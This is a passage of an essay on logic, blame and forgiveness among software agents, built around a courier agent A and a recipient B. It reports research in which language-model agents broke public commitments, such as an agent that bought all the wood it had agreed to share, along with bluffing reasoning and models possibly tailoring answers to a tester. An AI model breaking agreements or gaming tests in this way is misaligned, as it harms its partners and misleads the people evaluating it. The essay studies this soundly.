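The S5 model of knowledge cannot represent disbelieving, where an agent is certain that a true statement is false, because an agent in S5 can never rule out the actual world. It also cannot represent deep ignorance, where the question has never occurred to the agent. This undermines the third premise of the puzzle, because the definition of unintentional offence uses S5 and requires only that A did not know.

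### How an announcement removes an excuse

The news report changed the father's position, and the logic has to represent that change. The standard way to model an announcement of $p$, deleting every world where $p$ is not true, gives the wrong result here. Before the report, "the chocolate might be poisoned" is true only in the actual world, so deletion leaves only that world. With no other world accessible, the condition for $Ip$ holds trivially, and the father counts as excusably ignorant of what he has just heard. He also counts as ignorant of every other truth, including tautologies.

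The repair adds a new world and keeps all the existing ones. The new world contains the announcement, whatever follows from it, and every truth the agent was not ignorant of. Since the father now entertains a scenario where the chocolate might be poisoned, $Ip$ is false and he no longer has a full excuse. He also keeps the scenarios in which the bar is safe, which fits the story because he still thinks it probably is.

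*Ignorance as an excuse, formally* extends this to false news. If the report is untrue but contradicts nothing the father is aware of, he has no reason to dismiss it and would be to blame for ignoring it. If it plainly contradicts something he is aware of, he may go on disbelieving it and keep his excuse. Both verdicts are sensible, but they don't follow from the operator, since $I\varphi$ can hold only if $\varphi$ is true. When the announced statement is false, $I\varphi$ is false both before and after the announcement, so the formula doesn't capture any change in the father's position. A system that must handle unreliable messages would need a separate test for what an agent ought to have taken seriously.

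In the earlier example, A assigns a probability of 0.9 to B being a morning type. If that is enough for belief, A disbelieves that B is an evening type, and Peels would excuse it fully. If belief requires ruling the alternative out, A suspends judgment, and its excuse is partial. The operator $I$ supports the second verdict if A's scenarios include every possibility to which it gives some probability, because A then entertains the scenario in which B is an evening type and so is not excusably ignorant.

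If only ignorance mattered, a developer could protect its agents from blame by leaving things out of their models. An A that carefully represents a one-in-ten chance of harming B gets only a partial excuse, while an A built with no variable for anyone else's preferences is deeply ignorant and gets a full one.

### When A could have asked

An ignorant offender can still be blameworthy if the ignorance is culpable. Gamlund (2009), in *A Change of Heart*, sets out three levels of blameworthiness that moral and legal assessments distinguish. An agent acts intentionally if it aims at a harmful result or foresees it with practical certainty. It acts recklessly if it knowingly disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. It acts negligently if it is unaware of such a risk but could and should have been aware of it. Gamlund calls negligence a form of culpable ignorance.

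A knew of the risk to B, so the charge would be recklessness, and everything depends on whether the risk was unjustifiable. One way to decide is to ask what it would have cost to remove it. Suppose A could have sent B a message asking which hour it preferred, and B would have answered truthfully. A considerate A that knows B's type gets a total of 3 with a morning type and 2 with an evening type. Before asking, it therefore expects

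$$0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 2 = 2.9,$$

compared with the 2.4 it expects if it comes in the morning without asking. The answer is worth 0.5, so A should have asked if the message cost less than that.

More generally, if A's probability that B is a morning type is $q$, and $q$ is at least 5/8, the answer is worth $5(1-q)$. If sending the question subtracts 0.1 from that value, A may skip it once it is 98 per cent sure. If A is less sure than that and does not ask, its ignorance is culpable by the standard a considerate agent applies to itself. A selfish A would come in the morning whatever B replied, so the answer is worth nothing to it. We can still hold it to the considerate standard, just as a court does not ask a careless driver how much he values pedestrians.

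Under Naumov and Tao's logic of blame, A was not blameable, because neither hour was certain to suit B. The option of asking also changes this result, because A knows that asking B and then coming at the hour it names would suit B whatever its type. Once A can ask, it is blameable for giving B the wrong hour, even though it knows no more than before.

Its degree of blame is small, however, at about 0.1 on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure, compared with 0.9 for an A that knew B's type. Coming in the morning without asking raised the probability of the wrong hour by 0.1 compared with asking. Asking would have had an expected cost to A of 0.2, made up of 0.1 for the message and 0.1 for the one-in-ten chance of an evening trip, which costs one unit more. With $N = 10$ as before, the degree of blame is therefore $0.1 \times 0.98$. Peels likewise judges that the father who heard the news is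 to blame, but less so than if he had known.

If A has no variable for B's preferences, it cannot make this calculation, and it is still excused. If anyone is negligent, it is whoever built or deployed A and could have foreseen that its deliveries would matter to the people who receive them, and the excuse does not cover them.

### A rule with no defence of ignorance

Johnson's protocol is much stricter. Agents in the knowledge base propose, review and dispute entries, and those that break the rules face sanctions that escalate from warnings through rate limits and suspended privileges to bans. The protocol does not accept ignorance of the rules, or of one's own sanction status, as a valid defence. This directly contradicts Peels, who includes ignorance of one's obligations among the things that can excuse.

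Johnson gives several reasons for not accepting ignorance as a defence. Many agents are stateless: they keep no memory between interactions, so an agent sanctioned in one round may not know about it in the next. If ignorance were a defence, such agents could always use it. The protocol therefore lets agents and their operators look up the rules and each agent's status, and leaves it to them to check. Sanctions also contain damage, since a rate limit slows a harmful agent whether or not the agent understands why. Finally, the operator is responsible in any case, and the protocol notifies it at the higher levels of escalation so that it can pause and fix the agent. Johnson points out that under frameworks such as the EU AI Act, the deployer is responsible for a system's behaviour however autonomous the system is.

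Even this protocol allows for something like an excuse. When an agent's errors look random, which suggests a software fault, the protocol quarantines the agent instead of punishing it. Its votes count for less and its contributions go to a low-priority queue, but the sanctions against it don't escalate. If nobody repairs it within a set time, the ordinary sanctions apply. Systematically biased errors suggest hostile intent, so they don't qualify for this treatment. Johnson tested the protocol in a simulation with 100 agents, but the simulation did not test the graduated sanctions, so there is no evidence yet on how well the strict rule works.

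Peels and Johnson are partly answering different questions. Peels asks whether an agent deserves blame, while much of what Johnson calls a sanction would make sense even if the agent deserved none. You can take the car keys from someone who has just had a seizure at the wheel without thinking he did anything wrong. But the warnings and escalating penalties are also meant to deter, and an agent that could not have known the rule has some grounds to object to them.

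The strict rule is easier to defend for published rules than for preferences, because an agent knows where to find a published rule and can look it up with little effort. B's preferred hour is private until B reveals it, and B may have hundreds of other preferences that don't matter to a courier. If B had posted its delivery hours at a standard address, however, Johnson's argument would apply almost unchanged. Checking them would take so little effort that it would be worthwhile even if A were nearly certain of the answer, so by the calculation above A would have almost no excuse.

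### Forgiveness without blame

Gamlund calls the first premise, that forgiveness presupposes blame, the standard view. He illustrates it with two drivers who each hit and kill a girl. One was knowingly driving too fast. The other lost control on a patch of ice nobody could have predicted. Both are objectively responsible because each caused a death, but subjective responsibility depends on what a person intended, knew and foresaw, and only the first driver bears it. On the standard view, the girl's family has something to forgive only in the first case.

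Gamlund argues that this view is too narrow, mainly because of justified acts. His central case, adapted from Michael Walzer, is a politician who authorises the torture of a terrorist's innocent wife because nothing else will reveal the location of a nuclear bomb. Gamlund gives two arguments that the wife may still have something to forgive even if the politician was right, all things considered, to authorise the torture.

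One argument starts from disagreement over whether an act was justified. If I break a promise to take my wife to dinner because my mother has fallen ill, my wife can't reasonably reject my justification, so she has nothing to forgive. But the tortured woman can reasonably reject the politician's justification, because moral theories conflict over such cases and nobody could call her selfish for refusing to accept that her suffering was justified. She may therefore regard herself as wronged, and then she has something to forgive.

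The second argument applies even if she accepts the justification. The politician had a duty not to harm an innocent person, and a stronger duty outweighed it. Gamlund maintains that an outweighed duty keeps its force. He compares it to the desire of an aspiring vegetarian who gives in and eats a chicken sausage but still wants to be a vegetarian. What the politician did therefore leaves a "moral remainder", a term Gamlund takes from Bernard Williams, and the woman has to bear it. She can say that the politician did the right thing, that she would probably have done the same, and that she forgives him.

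Neil Levy holds that an ordinary wrong is no longer a wrong when something outweighs it, and that only what he calls categorical wrongs are still wrongs when outweighed. Gamlund suspects that this is partly a dispute about labels, but the underlying question is real and has an exact counterpart in the definition of offence. When A takes blood to the hospital, does the set of actions B was entitled to demand still include an evening delivery? If the emergency removes the delivery from that set, A has not offended B and there is nothing to forgive. If the delivery remains, A has committed an offence that it was right to commit. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so whoever writes the rules of entitlement has to choose between them.

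Luc Bovens raises a different objection, that the politician may owe the woman only an expression of regret for the consequences and for having been put in that position. An apology would be out of place because he is not culpable. Gamlund answers that regret leaves out the politician's choice to set a duty aside, and that an apology should acknowledge both this choice and the harm it did her. That seems right about what she might want to hear, but it is less clear that it refutes Bovens. He could agree that the politician should mention his choice and still deny that mentioning it amounts to admitting a wrong.

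Less of Gamlund's argument in "Forgiveness Without Blame" applies to an ignorant offender than the chapter's title might suggest. His argument about remainders depends on the politician having knowingly harmed someone, and A did not know that it was harming B. He mostly agrees with the standard view of excuses, and he accepts that the girl's family has nothing to forgive in the case of the driver who hit the ice.

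He makes one exception, for excuses that only reduce blame. In his example, a driver who has just heard that his own daughter has died in a fall is rushing home, too distressed to see the girl in time. Learning why he failed to stop may help the girl's family to forgive him, and they still have something to forgive because he bears some responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a compatible view from Russell, that a victim might partly excuse and partly forgive the same act but cannot wholly do both. An A that could have asked is also only partly excused, so it still has something to be forgiven.

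Gamlund goes further on self-forgiveness. The driver who hit the ice will probably feel terrible and wonder whether he could have done something differently, and Gamlund thinks this gives him something to forgive himself for. Margaret Holmgren replies that he needs to get rid of an unfounded sense of guilt by recognising that he did nothing wrong. Gamlund thinks this fails to take the driver's feelings seriously. Even if he is right about people, that is no reason to build self-forgiveness into an agent that has no such feelings. If A has wrongly lowered its own reliability score after a blameless error, it should correct the score.

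### Saying "I forgive you"

Some philosophers think forgiveness consists in saying the words, not in any change of feeling or belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways of understanding "I forgive you", based on J. L. Austin's theory of speech acts (things people do by speaking). The words may reveal B's attitude, that it believes A wronged it and has got over its resentment. They may commit B to future conduct, as a promise does. Or they may be a declaration, which brings about what it describes, as when an umpire calls a player out.

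A program can implement forgiveness as a commitment or as a declaration, and the results differ if B doesn't act on it. Suppose B sends A the message "I forgive you" and then keeps refusing to let A choose the hour. If the message was a commitment, B has broken it and has arguably wronged A. If it was a declaration, A's status in some shared register changed to "forgiven" when B sent the message, whatever B did next. People who think forgiveness consists in changed behaviour would say B never forgave A.

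*Forgiveness as a Speech Act in Logic of Action* (2020) examines these ideas using Nuel Belnap's logic of action, in which the basic statement is that an agent sees to it that something is the case. It argues that philosophers who treat forgiveness as a speech act have misapplied speech act theory, and it rejects the proposal that "I forgive you" can be a commitment and a declaration at the same time. If that is correct, the designers of a protocol would need two separate messages, one that changes the register and another that binds B.

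The same article distinguishes refusing to forgive from refraining from forgiving, and traces the difference to a decision with two levels. In the delivery example, B might consider A's request and turn it down, or might not consider it at all. A log that records only whether B has forgiven A would have the same entry in both cases. But A has reason to treat them differently, because asking again may be pointless after a refusal but reasonable if B has not yet decided.

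There are objections to treating all forgiveness as a speech act. People forgive without telling anyone, and they forgive the dead. They also say "I forgive you" sincerely and then find that they can't stop resenting the other person. Defenders can answer that only some forgiveness works through speech, but then it is often unclear what someone's forgiveness has changed. *I forgive you!* presents two preregistered studies of what ordinary people think a speaker does by saying these words. It starts from the complaint that no account of forgiveness is yet empirically adequate. Software agents avoid some of these problems because their designers can define what a message does.

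Telling someone that you forgive him implies that he did something wrong, which can offend him if he didn't. Among machines the problem is more practical. If B records a blameless A as "forgiven" in the register, any agent that follows the standard usage will infer that A was at fault and may trust it less. Philosophers disagree about whether B can forgive a blameless A at all. Konstan writes that "one cannot forgive an innocent person", while Pettigrove, Russell and Scarre think that one can but shouldn't. On either view, the register needs a separate entry for "excused".

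### What forgiving an unintentional offence can mean

In a formal system, B can do two things that deserve to be called forgiving an unintentional offence.

B can drop a response that it was entitled to have before it learned that A was ignorant. Suppose that when the parcel arrives, B thinks it equally likely that A knew its type and that A was ignorant but could have asked. A's degree of blame would be 0.9 in the first case and about 0.1 in the second, so the expected blame is 0.5. Suppose also that B takes away A's choice of hour for a number of deliveries equal to ten times the expected blame. B starts with a penalty of five deliveries, which is reasonable on its evidence. When B learns that A was ignorant, the expected blame falls to about 0.1 and the penalty to about one delivery.

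Most philosophers would say that B has excused A for those four deliveries. We can still call this forgiveness in a wider sense, if forgiveness means giving up a negative response to something one still counts as an offence. The morning delivery remains an offence after B learns the truth, but B has changed its estimate of how much A is to blame.

B can also forgive A's failure to ask. This accounts for the one remaining delivery, and it is forgiveness in the standard sense, because A could have sent a message for 0.1 and didn't. If A had no way of asking, or was so sure of B's type that asking was not worth the 0.1, A's silence was not a fault under the considerate standard, and B has nothing of this kind to forgive.

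The exact numbers depend on $N$, on the price of a message and on how B converts blame into penalties, but the difference between the two parts does not. An agent that knows A was ignorant and still imposes all five deliveries is making an error about A, as B did when it misread A's motives and lost nearly all its trust in A. Imposing only the one remaining delivery involves no such error. The agent can keep or waive that penalty, and no further fact about what A knew will settle the choice.

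## Forgiving an offender by informing it

When B learns that A did not know B's type, B can cut the penalty from five deliveries to one. But if B does nothing else, A will come in the morning again, because it still thinks B is probably a morning type. B can correct this belief by telling A which hour it prefers. A then has no excuse for another morning delivery, and B has a reason to forgive the first one.

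There is no standard procedure for this. The one below is a new combination of ideas from epistemic logic, distributed computing and Bayesian inference:

1. B establishes that A did not know B's preference.
2. B tells A the preference.
3. A comes to know it.
4. A would have acted otherwise had it known.
5. A acts otherwise next time.

B forgives A by informing it when these steps lead B to give up its response to the offence. Those who think there is nothing to forgive if A was fully ignorant can call the result an excuse, but the steps are the same.

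### Finding out what A knew, and telling it

B must establish A's ignorance to forgive the first delivery, but not to send the message. If A knew B's type all along, the message adds nothing, and B needs some other reason to forgive. B can check the logs to see whether it ever sent A its preferred hour or posted it where A would have read it. If A lets others inspect its beliefs, B can also look up the probability of 0.9 that A gave to the wrong type. A missing log entry is weaker evidence than that probability, since A could have heard from a neighbour. If B cannot tell what A knew, a third agent may be able to.

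A has to learn the preference from someone, though not necessarily from B. Sometimes a bare complaint is enough. If the only hours are morning and evening, A can infer from "the morning was bad" that it should come in the evening. If A could also come in the afternoon, it cannot tell from the same complaint which of the other two hours B prefers, so the message should name the hour. B can check this step by keeping a copy of what it sent.

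### Announcements and acknowledgements

Deleting worlds, the standard model of an announcement, gave the wrong result for the father with the poisoned chocolate, but it suits an A that is merely unsure of B's type. B announces that it is an evening type, the world where B is a morning type disappears, and A knows B's type because only one world is left. In general, write $[!\varphi]\psi$ for "after a true announcement of $\varphi$, $\psi$ holds". Then

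$$w \vDash [!\varphi]\psi \quad\text{if and only if}\quad w \nvDash \varphi \ \text{ or }\ \psi \text{ holds at } w \text{ once every world without } \varphi \text{ is gone}.$$

This works only if A's model already distinguishes the two types. If A has no variable for B's preferences, there is no world to remove, so the message must add something to A's model. *Ignorance as an excuse, formally* makes this kind of repair for agents that never considered a question.

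The logic in *Ignorance as an excuse, formally* also affects what B should write. One of its rules implies that an announcement ends A's excusable ignorance of a fact only if the fact follows from the announcement together with truths of which A was not excusably ignorant. "I work nights" therefore informs A only if A is already aware that night workers sleep in the morning. Under the same logic, telling an agent that it is ignorant of a fact ends that ignorance, so by writing "you didn't know that I am an evening type", B acknowledges A's excuse for the first delivery and removes it for the next.

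Removing worlds also assumes that the announcement is public, meaning that everyone hears it and everyone knows that everyone heard it. If the message travels over a network, B cannot rule out that it was lost, even when A has received and understood it. A then knows B's type, but B does not know that A knows.

*Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (2016) describes the Knowledge of Preconditions principle from distributed computing. If something must be true whenever an agent performs an action, the agent must know it is true whenever it performs that action. Suppose A's program guarantees that A delivers in the evening only to evening types. Then A must know B's type before it sets out in the evening. Suppose also that B's program guarantees that B treats a second morning delivery as deliberate only if A knew B's type. Then B must know that A knew, so it needs an acknowledgement from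 A.

After A acknowledges the message, A doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived. B could confirm it, and A could confirm the confirmation, but they would never reach common knowledge, where everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. Agents that must act simultaneously need common knowledge of the preconditions, but agents that act in a fixed order need only nested knowledge, such as B's knowing that A knows. A delivers first and B responds afterwards, so B needs only one acknowledgement.

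A must also still know B's type when it next sets out. *Null Messages, Information and Coordination* (2022) defines an agent as knowing a fact at a given time if the fact holds in every possible history that would have left the agent in its state at that time. If A wipes its memory overnight, it could know B's type on Monday but not on Tuesday. B can check this by asking A, shortly before the delivery, when it plans to come. A reply of "Message received" would be poor evidence because a program can send it without reading the message.

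### Whether knowing would have made a difference

A's ignorance may not have caused the offence. The selfish A did not know B's type, but it would have come in the morning anyway. B therefore needs a counterfactual test of whether A would have chosen an action better for B if it had known B's type and everything else had been the same. A considerate A passes because, when B is an evening type, coming in the evening gives a total of 2 and coming in the morning gives −3. A selfish A fails because it gets 1 in the morning and 0 in the evening.

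Without this test, B would forgive an agent for a reason that had no effect on what it did. But passing shows only that A cares about B enough to make this particular sacrifice, which may not be much. With the payoffs used so far, A loses 1 unit by travelling in the evening instead of the morning and B gains 6, so any caring coefficient above 1/6 is enough. If A lost 3 units instead, the coefficient would have to exceed 1/2.

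With software, B may be able to run the test directly. If A's operator has saved its state from before the delivery, the operator can restore a copy, add the missing fact and run the decision again. One run is enough for a deterministic program. A language model needs many runs because it may answer differently each time. It may also treat the added sentence as a hint about what the tester wants. To check for this, the operator could compare these runs with others where the added sentence states a preference unrelated to the hour.

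If nobody can rerun A's decision, B can ask A what it would have done had it been informed. But a selfish A has an incentive to claim it would have acted considerately, so B has to rely mainly on what A does next.

### The next delivery as a test

Suppose that B trusts A to be considerate with probability 0.70 and knows that A was ignorant, so the first morning delivery does not change this figure. B now informs A. A considerate A will deliver in the evening with probability 0.95, since something may still go wrong. A selfish A will do so with probability 0.20, perhaps because its route happens to bring it past. Bayes' rule gives B's trust after each possible delivery:

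| Next delivery | A is considerate and does this | A is selfish and does this | B's trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening | 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665 | 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.060 | 0.665 / 0.725 ≈ 0.92 |
| Morning | 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035 | 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.240 | 0.035 / 0.275 ≈ 0.13 |

Informing A repairs the offence and also tests whether A is selfish. If B kept quiet, A would come in the morning again and B would get −4. After the message, B's expected payoff is 0.725 × 2 + 0.275 × (−4) = 0.35. Even if B were certain that A was selfish, sending the message would raise B's expected payoff from −4 to −2.8. The test works because the two kinds of agent respond differently to the message. Without it, both would come in the morning, and B's trust would stay at 0.70 however many parcels arrived.

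B should not expect the message to raise its trust in A on average, because 0.92 and 0.13, weighted by their probabilities, average exactly 0.70. B does gain a more accurate opinion of A, though it may be a worse one.

The acknowledgement affects how severely B should judge a failure. Suppose the network loses one message in ten, and A always delivers in the morning if it doesn't receive the message. A second morning delivery then lowers B's trust to about 0.29 if B has no acknowledgement, instead of 0.13 if it has one, because the message may never have arrived. An evening delivery raises B's trust to 0.92 either way.

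The 0.20 probability that a selfish A delivers in the evening may be too low if A wants to keep B as a customer and knows that B is watching. If the probability is 0.80, an evening delivery raises B's trust only to about 0.73. B is then more likely to get its parcel at the right hour but learns less about why A delivered it then.

B can forgive A before the next delivery if it has already run the counterfactual test, since whether A would have acted differently is a fact about the first delivery. If B has no such result, it can forgive provisionally and use the next delivery as evidence. A second morning delivery weakens B's reason for having forgiven the first, because A now looks like an agent that would have come in the morning anyway, even though it was ignorant the first time.

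Forgiving an agent that then repeats the offence is also a problem in philosophy. *Forgiveness and the Problem of Repeated Offences* argues that such cases challenge the dominant account, on which forgiving means overcoming the attitudes, such as resentment, that a wrong warrants. B can avoid part of the difficulty by keeping separate records of what A knew at each delivery and how far B trusts A. The second morning delivery lowers B's trust but does not change the record of what A knew. If A knew B's type by then, the new offence is not unintentional, and B has to decide separately whether to forgive it.

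### Whether agents act on what they have told each other

The calculation assumes that a considerate A will almost always act on a message it has understood. Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, tested a related assumption on pairs of language-model agents. The agents buy materials such as wood, stone and gold from a shared stock to complete private projects, and neither can see what the other's projects require. Each can send up to five messages before they buy simultaneously. If their combined orders exceed the stock of any material (an "overdraw"), neither gets anything.

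Each game had four rounds. The researchers varied how far the two agents' goals conflicted, whether one agent's memory reset between rounds, and whether the projects changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 games (2,880 rounds) against copies of themselves and against each other. The researchers used only scenarios that every model could solve alone when shown both agents' projects, so poor individual reasoning does not explain the failures.

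In the most competitive scenarios, pairs that could talk earned 63.2 per cent of the best possible joint reward, compared with 18.0 per cent for pairs that could not. But agents often failed to do what they had said they would. Overdraws spoiled 15.7 per cent of rounds. According to a language model's labels of the transcripts, agents broke a public commitment in 17.1 per cent of all rounds and in 41.7 per cent of the overdrawn ones. These figures are approximate, because on a sample of 40 rounds the model's labels for broken commitments agreed with a human's at a kappa of 0.63 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement).

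In one game, an agent proposed to take two stone and eight wood and leave its partner eight stone and two wood. The partner accepted and bought that amount. The first agent then recalculated its purchase, noticed that ten wood would let it run its best project twice, and bought ten. The stock held only ten wood, so both got nothing. The first agent's private reasoning mentioned roughly how much stone the partner had discussed taking, but not its own eight-wood limit.

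To find out how much of the trouble came from ignorance, Yao and colleagues ran another 120 games with Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, in which both agents could see all the projects from the start. This is in effect a counterfactual test on a whole set of agents instead of one offender.

| Share of rounds (%) | Private projects | Both agents see all projects |
|---|---|---|
| Agents hold incompatible beliefs about the situation | 37.5 | 1.0 |
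| Overdraw | 12.3 | 8.1 |
| Broken public commitment | 14.8 | 13.8 |
| Best possible joint result | 52.9 | 50.0 |

Full information almost eliminated the incompatible beliefs and prevented about a third of the overdraws, but it hardly affected broken commitments. The informed agents also repeated poor allocations more often. They did so in 46.7 per cent of the cases where they could have improved on the allocation, up from 23.1 per cent.

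If informed agents break commitments this often, 0.95 is probably too high for a considerate A built on a similar model. At 0.85, for example, a second morning delivery would lower B's trust to about 0.30 instead of 0.13, because forgetfulness would be a more plausible explanation.

The experiment cannot show how many of the broken commitments were lapses rather than rational defections, a question Yao and colleagues leave to future work. The agents were instructed to maximise their own reward, and the sample reply included private reasoning about bluffing. An overdraw benefits neither agent, which makes deliberate exploitation less likely in those rounds, but an agent may have gambled that its partner would take less. Flagship models, which the study did not test, may be better at keeping agreements.

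Some of the results are still useful to B. Pairs repeated the same purchases in only 0.6 per cent of cases after an overdraw, which was obvious, but in 29.2 per cent after a round that was merely disappointing. B should therefore not expect A to notice a mild harm on its own. Prompting agents to guess what the other wants may not help. In a small trial with 20 games per prompt, telling agents to disclose their projects raised the share of optimal rounds from 20.7 to 28.8 per cent, while telling them to reason about their partner's goals lowered it to 16.3 per cent.

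Where A stores the information may matter too. In the full-information games it was in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. Yao and colleagues suggest that agents may rely on such instructions more than on the same facts given in conversation. They also recommend "commitment scaffolds" to close the gap between what agents say and what they do. For a courier, this could be a delivery record that its route planner must consult. If B could see the new hour in that record, it would have good evidence that A had taken in B's message.

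### False reports and misuse

B might lie about its preference. *STEER* (2024), which assesses the economic rationality of language models, distinguishes a decision-maker that knows other agents' true preferences from one that must ask and may get dishonest answers. With the payoffs used so far, B has no reason to lie to a considerate A, because it gets 2 by telling the truth and 0 or −4 by lying. B does have a reason to lie when its preference is too weak to justify A's trouble. Suppose B gets 1 from a morning delivery and 1.5 from an evening one, and the two agents' combined payoffs are 2 and 1.5. A considerate A that knew this would come in the morning. If B pretends that it gets −4 from a morning delivery, A comes in the evening, so B gains 0.5 and A loses 1.

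The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism discourages such exaggeration by charging each agent for the cost its report imposes on others. Here B would pay A one unit for an evening delivery. The mild evening type would be left with 0.5, less than the 1 it gets in the morning, so it would tell the truth. The real evening type would still pay, since 1 is much better than −4. However, the fee is hard to justify if B was already entitled to its preferred hour, because B would be paying A not to offend it. Alternatively, A could let B choose the hour without saying how strongly it feels. B would then gain nothing by exaggerating, but A would sometimes make an inconvenient trip for a small benefit to B.

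B might also invent a grievance to collect compensation. Informing makes this less attractive, because A will act on the false report. A morning type that claims to be an evening type gets 0 instead of 2 from every later delivery, so a single payment of 3 leaves it worse off after two deliveries. B could avoid this loss by announcing a change of taste as soon as it is paid, so A should be suspicious of preferences that change just after a payment.

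A more serious danger is that A uses the truth against B. Once the spiteful A that came in the evening to spoil B's day knows B's type, its own payoff minus B's is 1 − (−4) = 5 for the morning and 0 − 2 = −2 for the evening, so it comes in the morning. The message would change B's payoff from 2, its best, to −4, its worst. But B is sending the message because A came in the morning while ignorant of B's type. A spiteful A with the same beliefs would not have done that unless it slipped, so the offence is evidence against this kind of spite.

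It is not evidence about who else may hear. If B explains that it is out every morning, that reason would be more useful to a burglar than the hour. B should disclose only what A needs for the delivery. *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (2024) offers some support for selective explanation. In its simulations, a society whose agents gave reasons based on values resolved conflicts better than one whose agents shared everything or one whose agents shared their rules. The agents that gave reasons based on values also had higher overall payoffs, counting both the results of their own actions and others' reactions. Both advantages were large, at more than 0.8 standard deviations, but simulated agents cannot show how real eavesdroppers would behave.

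### Inability and changing preferences

A may understand the message but be unable to comply. *AI Apology* describes a classification that goes back to Mayer and colleagues' 1995 work on trust in organisations and separates failures of ability, integrity and benevolence. If A delivers in the morning again because its evening road is closed, that is a failure of ability and is little evidence of how much A cares. When A acknowledges the message, it should therefore say whether it can come in the evening. If it can't come at any better hour, its next morning delivery harms B only in the way bad weather would, so there is no offence to forgive.

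Occasional failures are harder to judge. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) derives a rule for how many defections, or failures to cooperate, an agent should forgive. It assumes that a cooperative partner defects by accident with probability $\varepsilon$, below one half, and that a hostile partner cooperates by accident equally often. If $\pi$ is the prior probability that the partner is cooperative, the agent forgives $k$ defections in $h$ rounds as long as cooperation remains the likelier explanation, which means that

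$$k < \frac{1}{2}\left(h + \frac{\ln\bigl(\pi/(1-\pi)\bigr)}{\ln\bigl((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon\bigr)}\right).$$

With $\pi = 0.70$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, B would forgive one failure in two deliveries or two in four. It would forgive a failure in a single delivery only if accidents happened more than 30 per cent of the time. The earlier figures are stricter because they assume that a selfish A sometimes comes in the evening for its own convenience, which makes a good delivery weaker evidence. Under that assumption, one morning and one evening delivery leave B's trust at about 0.41. Both calculations treat accidents as independent, but a van that breaks down on Monday may still be broken on Tuesday, so B should not count two failures from one cause as two pieces of evidence.

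B may not know its own preference, perhaps because it is an assistant that has only just begun acting for someone. It can't truthfully announce a type, but it can report its uncertainty. If B says that the two types are equally likely and a considerate A believes it, A's probability that B is a morning type drops to 1/2, below the break-even point of 5/8, so A changes its hour. B can also try both hours and report which was better.

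Finally, preferences change. If B becomes a morning type and tells nobody, an A that keeps coming in the evening has a new excuse. B is better placed to prevent this because it knows first, but A should still ask again from time to time. If $q$ is the probability that B has become a morning type, the answer raises the expected payoff from the next delivery alone by $3q$. If asking lowers the payoff by 0.1, A should therefore ask once $q$ exceeds 1/30. With a one per cent chance of a change before each delivery, this happens at the fourth delivery.

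The negotiation games give some evidence that agents are careless about this. When the projects stayed the same, proposals that a partner followed exactly led to optimal results about as often as to poor ones (16.9 and 15.5 per cent). When the projects changed every round, the figures were 14.4 and 20.9 per cent. Agents typically made these proposals in the first message of a round, before either agent had said what it now needed.

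## How an agent decides whether to forgive

B often has to respond to an offence before it knows what A knew, and even when B knows everything, there may still be a penalty that it can keep or waive. Researchers have proposed several rules that a program could use to decide whether to forgive. Some take their inputs from psychological studies of when people forgive. Others come from the theory of repeated games, which judges a rule by how well the agents that follow it do over many rounds.

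### Weighing the factors

Punishing someone for an accident can backfire. Vasalou and Pitt (2005), in *Reinventing Forgiveness*, point out that an online trader whose reputation suffers because it sent the wrong product by mistake may become angry and less compliant, and may leave the community. They propose a model in which the victim starts out with a negative attitude to the offender, and six factors can overcome it:

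- how severe the offence was,
- how often the offender has offended before, and how severely,
- whether the offence looks intentional,
- whether the offender has apologised or made repairs,
- what the victim has gained and lost from their earlier dealings, and
- how much empathy the victim feels.

Severity, frequency and intent together give a "judgment of offence". Each can be high or low, and each of the eight combinations has its own percentage for forgiveness. The model then looks up that judgment together with repairs, past dealings and empathy, because an apology that is enough for a minor offence may not be enough for a serious one. In one example, a student called Nick hands in a team assignment two days late, which will probably lower everyone's grade. The offence is severe, but he has always been on time before and had exams the previous week. His teammates forgive him, and he offers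 to do more of the next assignment.

The tables list 56 combinations, and Vasalou and Pitt left every percentage blank. They planned to ask members of the community to rate offences for intent, severity and frequency, which would have filled in eight of the percentages. There was reason to expect the raters to disagree, because an earlier study of romantic partners by Boon and Sulsky had found that people differed more over how to weigh such factors when judging forgiveness than when judging blame.

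A table of highs and lows also has awkward jumps, since a tiny increase in severity can move an offence from one column to another. A later version of the model avoids this with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. Take a first offence that is "severe" to degree 0.7 and "intentional" to degree 0.2. In one common method, every rule applies to the extent that its conditions hold, and the output is the weighted average of what the rules recommend. With invented percentages, the calculation looks like this:

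| Intent | Severity | Forgiveness under this rule | Weight of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 90% | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 |
| Low | High | 60% | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 |
| High | Low | 50% | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 |
| High | High | 20% | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 |

The weighted average is 61 per cent. If severity rises slightly, the result falls slightly.

The 0.2 for intent means that the offence was somewhat intentional. Usually, though, A either knew its type or didn't, and B is unsure which. Multiplying the degrees, as above, happens to give the same result as treating 0.2 as a probability. Other fuzzy methods weight each rule by its least satisfied condition, which here gives 59 per cent, a different result from the probabilistic one. A designer who wants to represent B's uncertainty about A's knowledge should therefore use probabilities.

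In *The role of emotions in online social dilemmas* (2008), Vasalou built a forgiveness framework into software that gives victims reasons to forgive.

Any model with several factors also needs a rule for combining them. *Mathematics of Forgiveness* (2002), a psychological study, explains that any apology helps if people add the factors, but a weak one can do harm if they average them. Suppose the other factors put B's willingness to forgive at 80 out of 100, and A offers a half-hearted apology worth 40. An equal average lowers B's willingness to 60. If B's willingness had started at 20, the same apology would have raised it to 30. An offender should therefore sometimes withhold a weak apology from a victim that averages.

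### Transgression records

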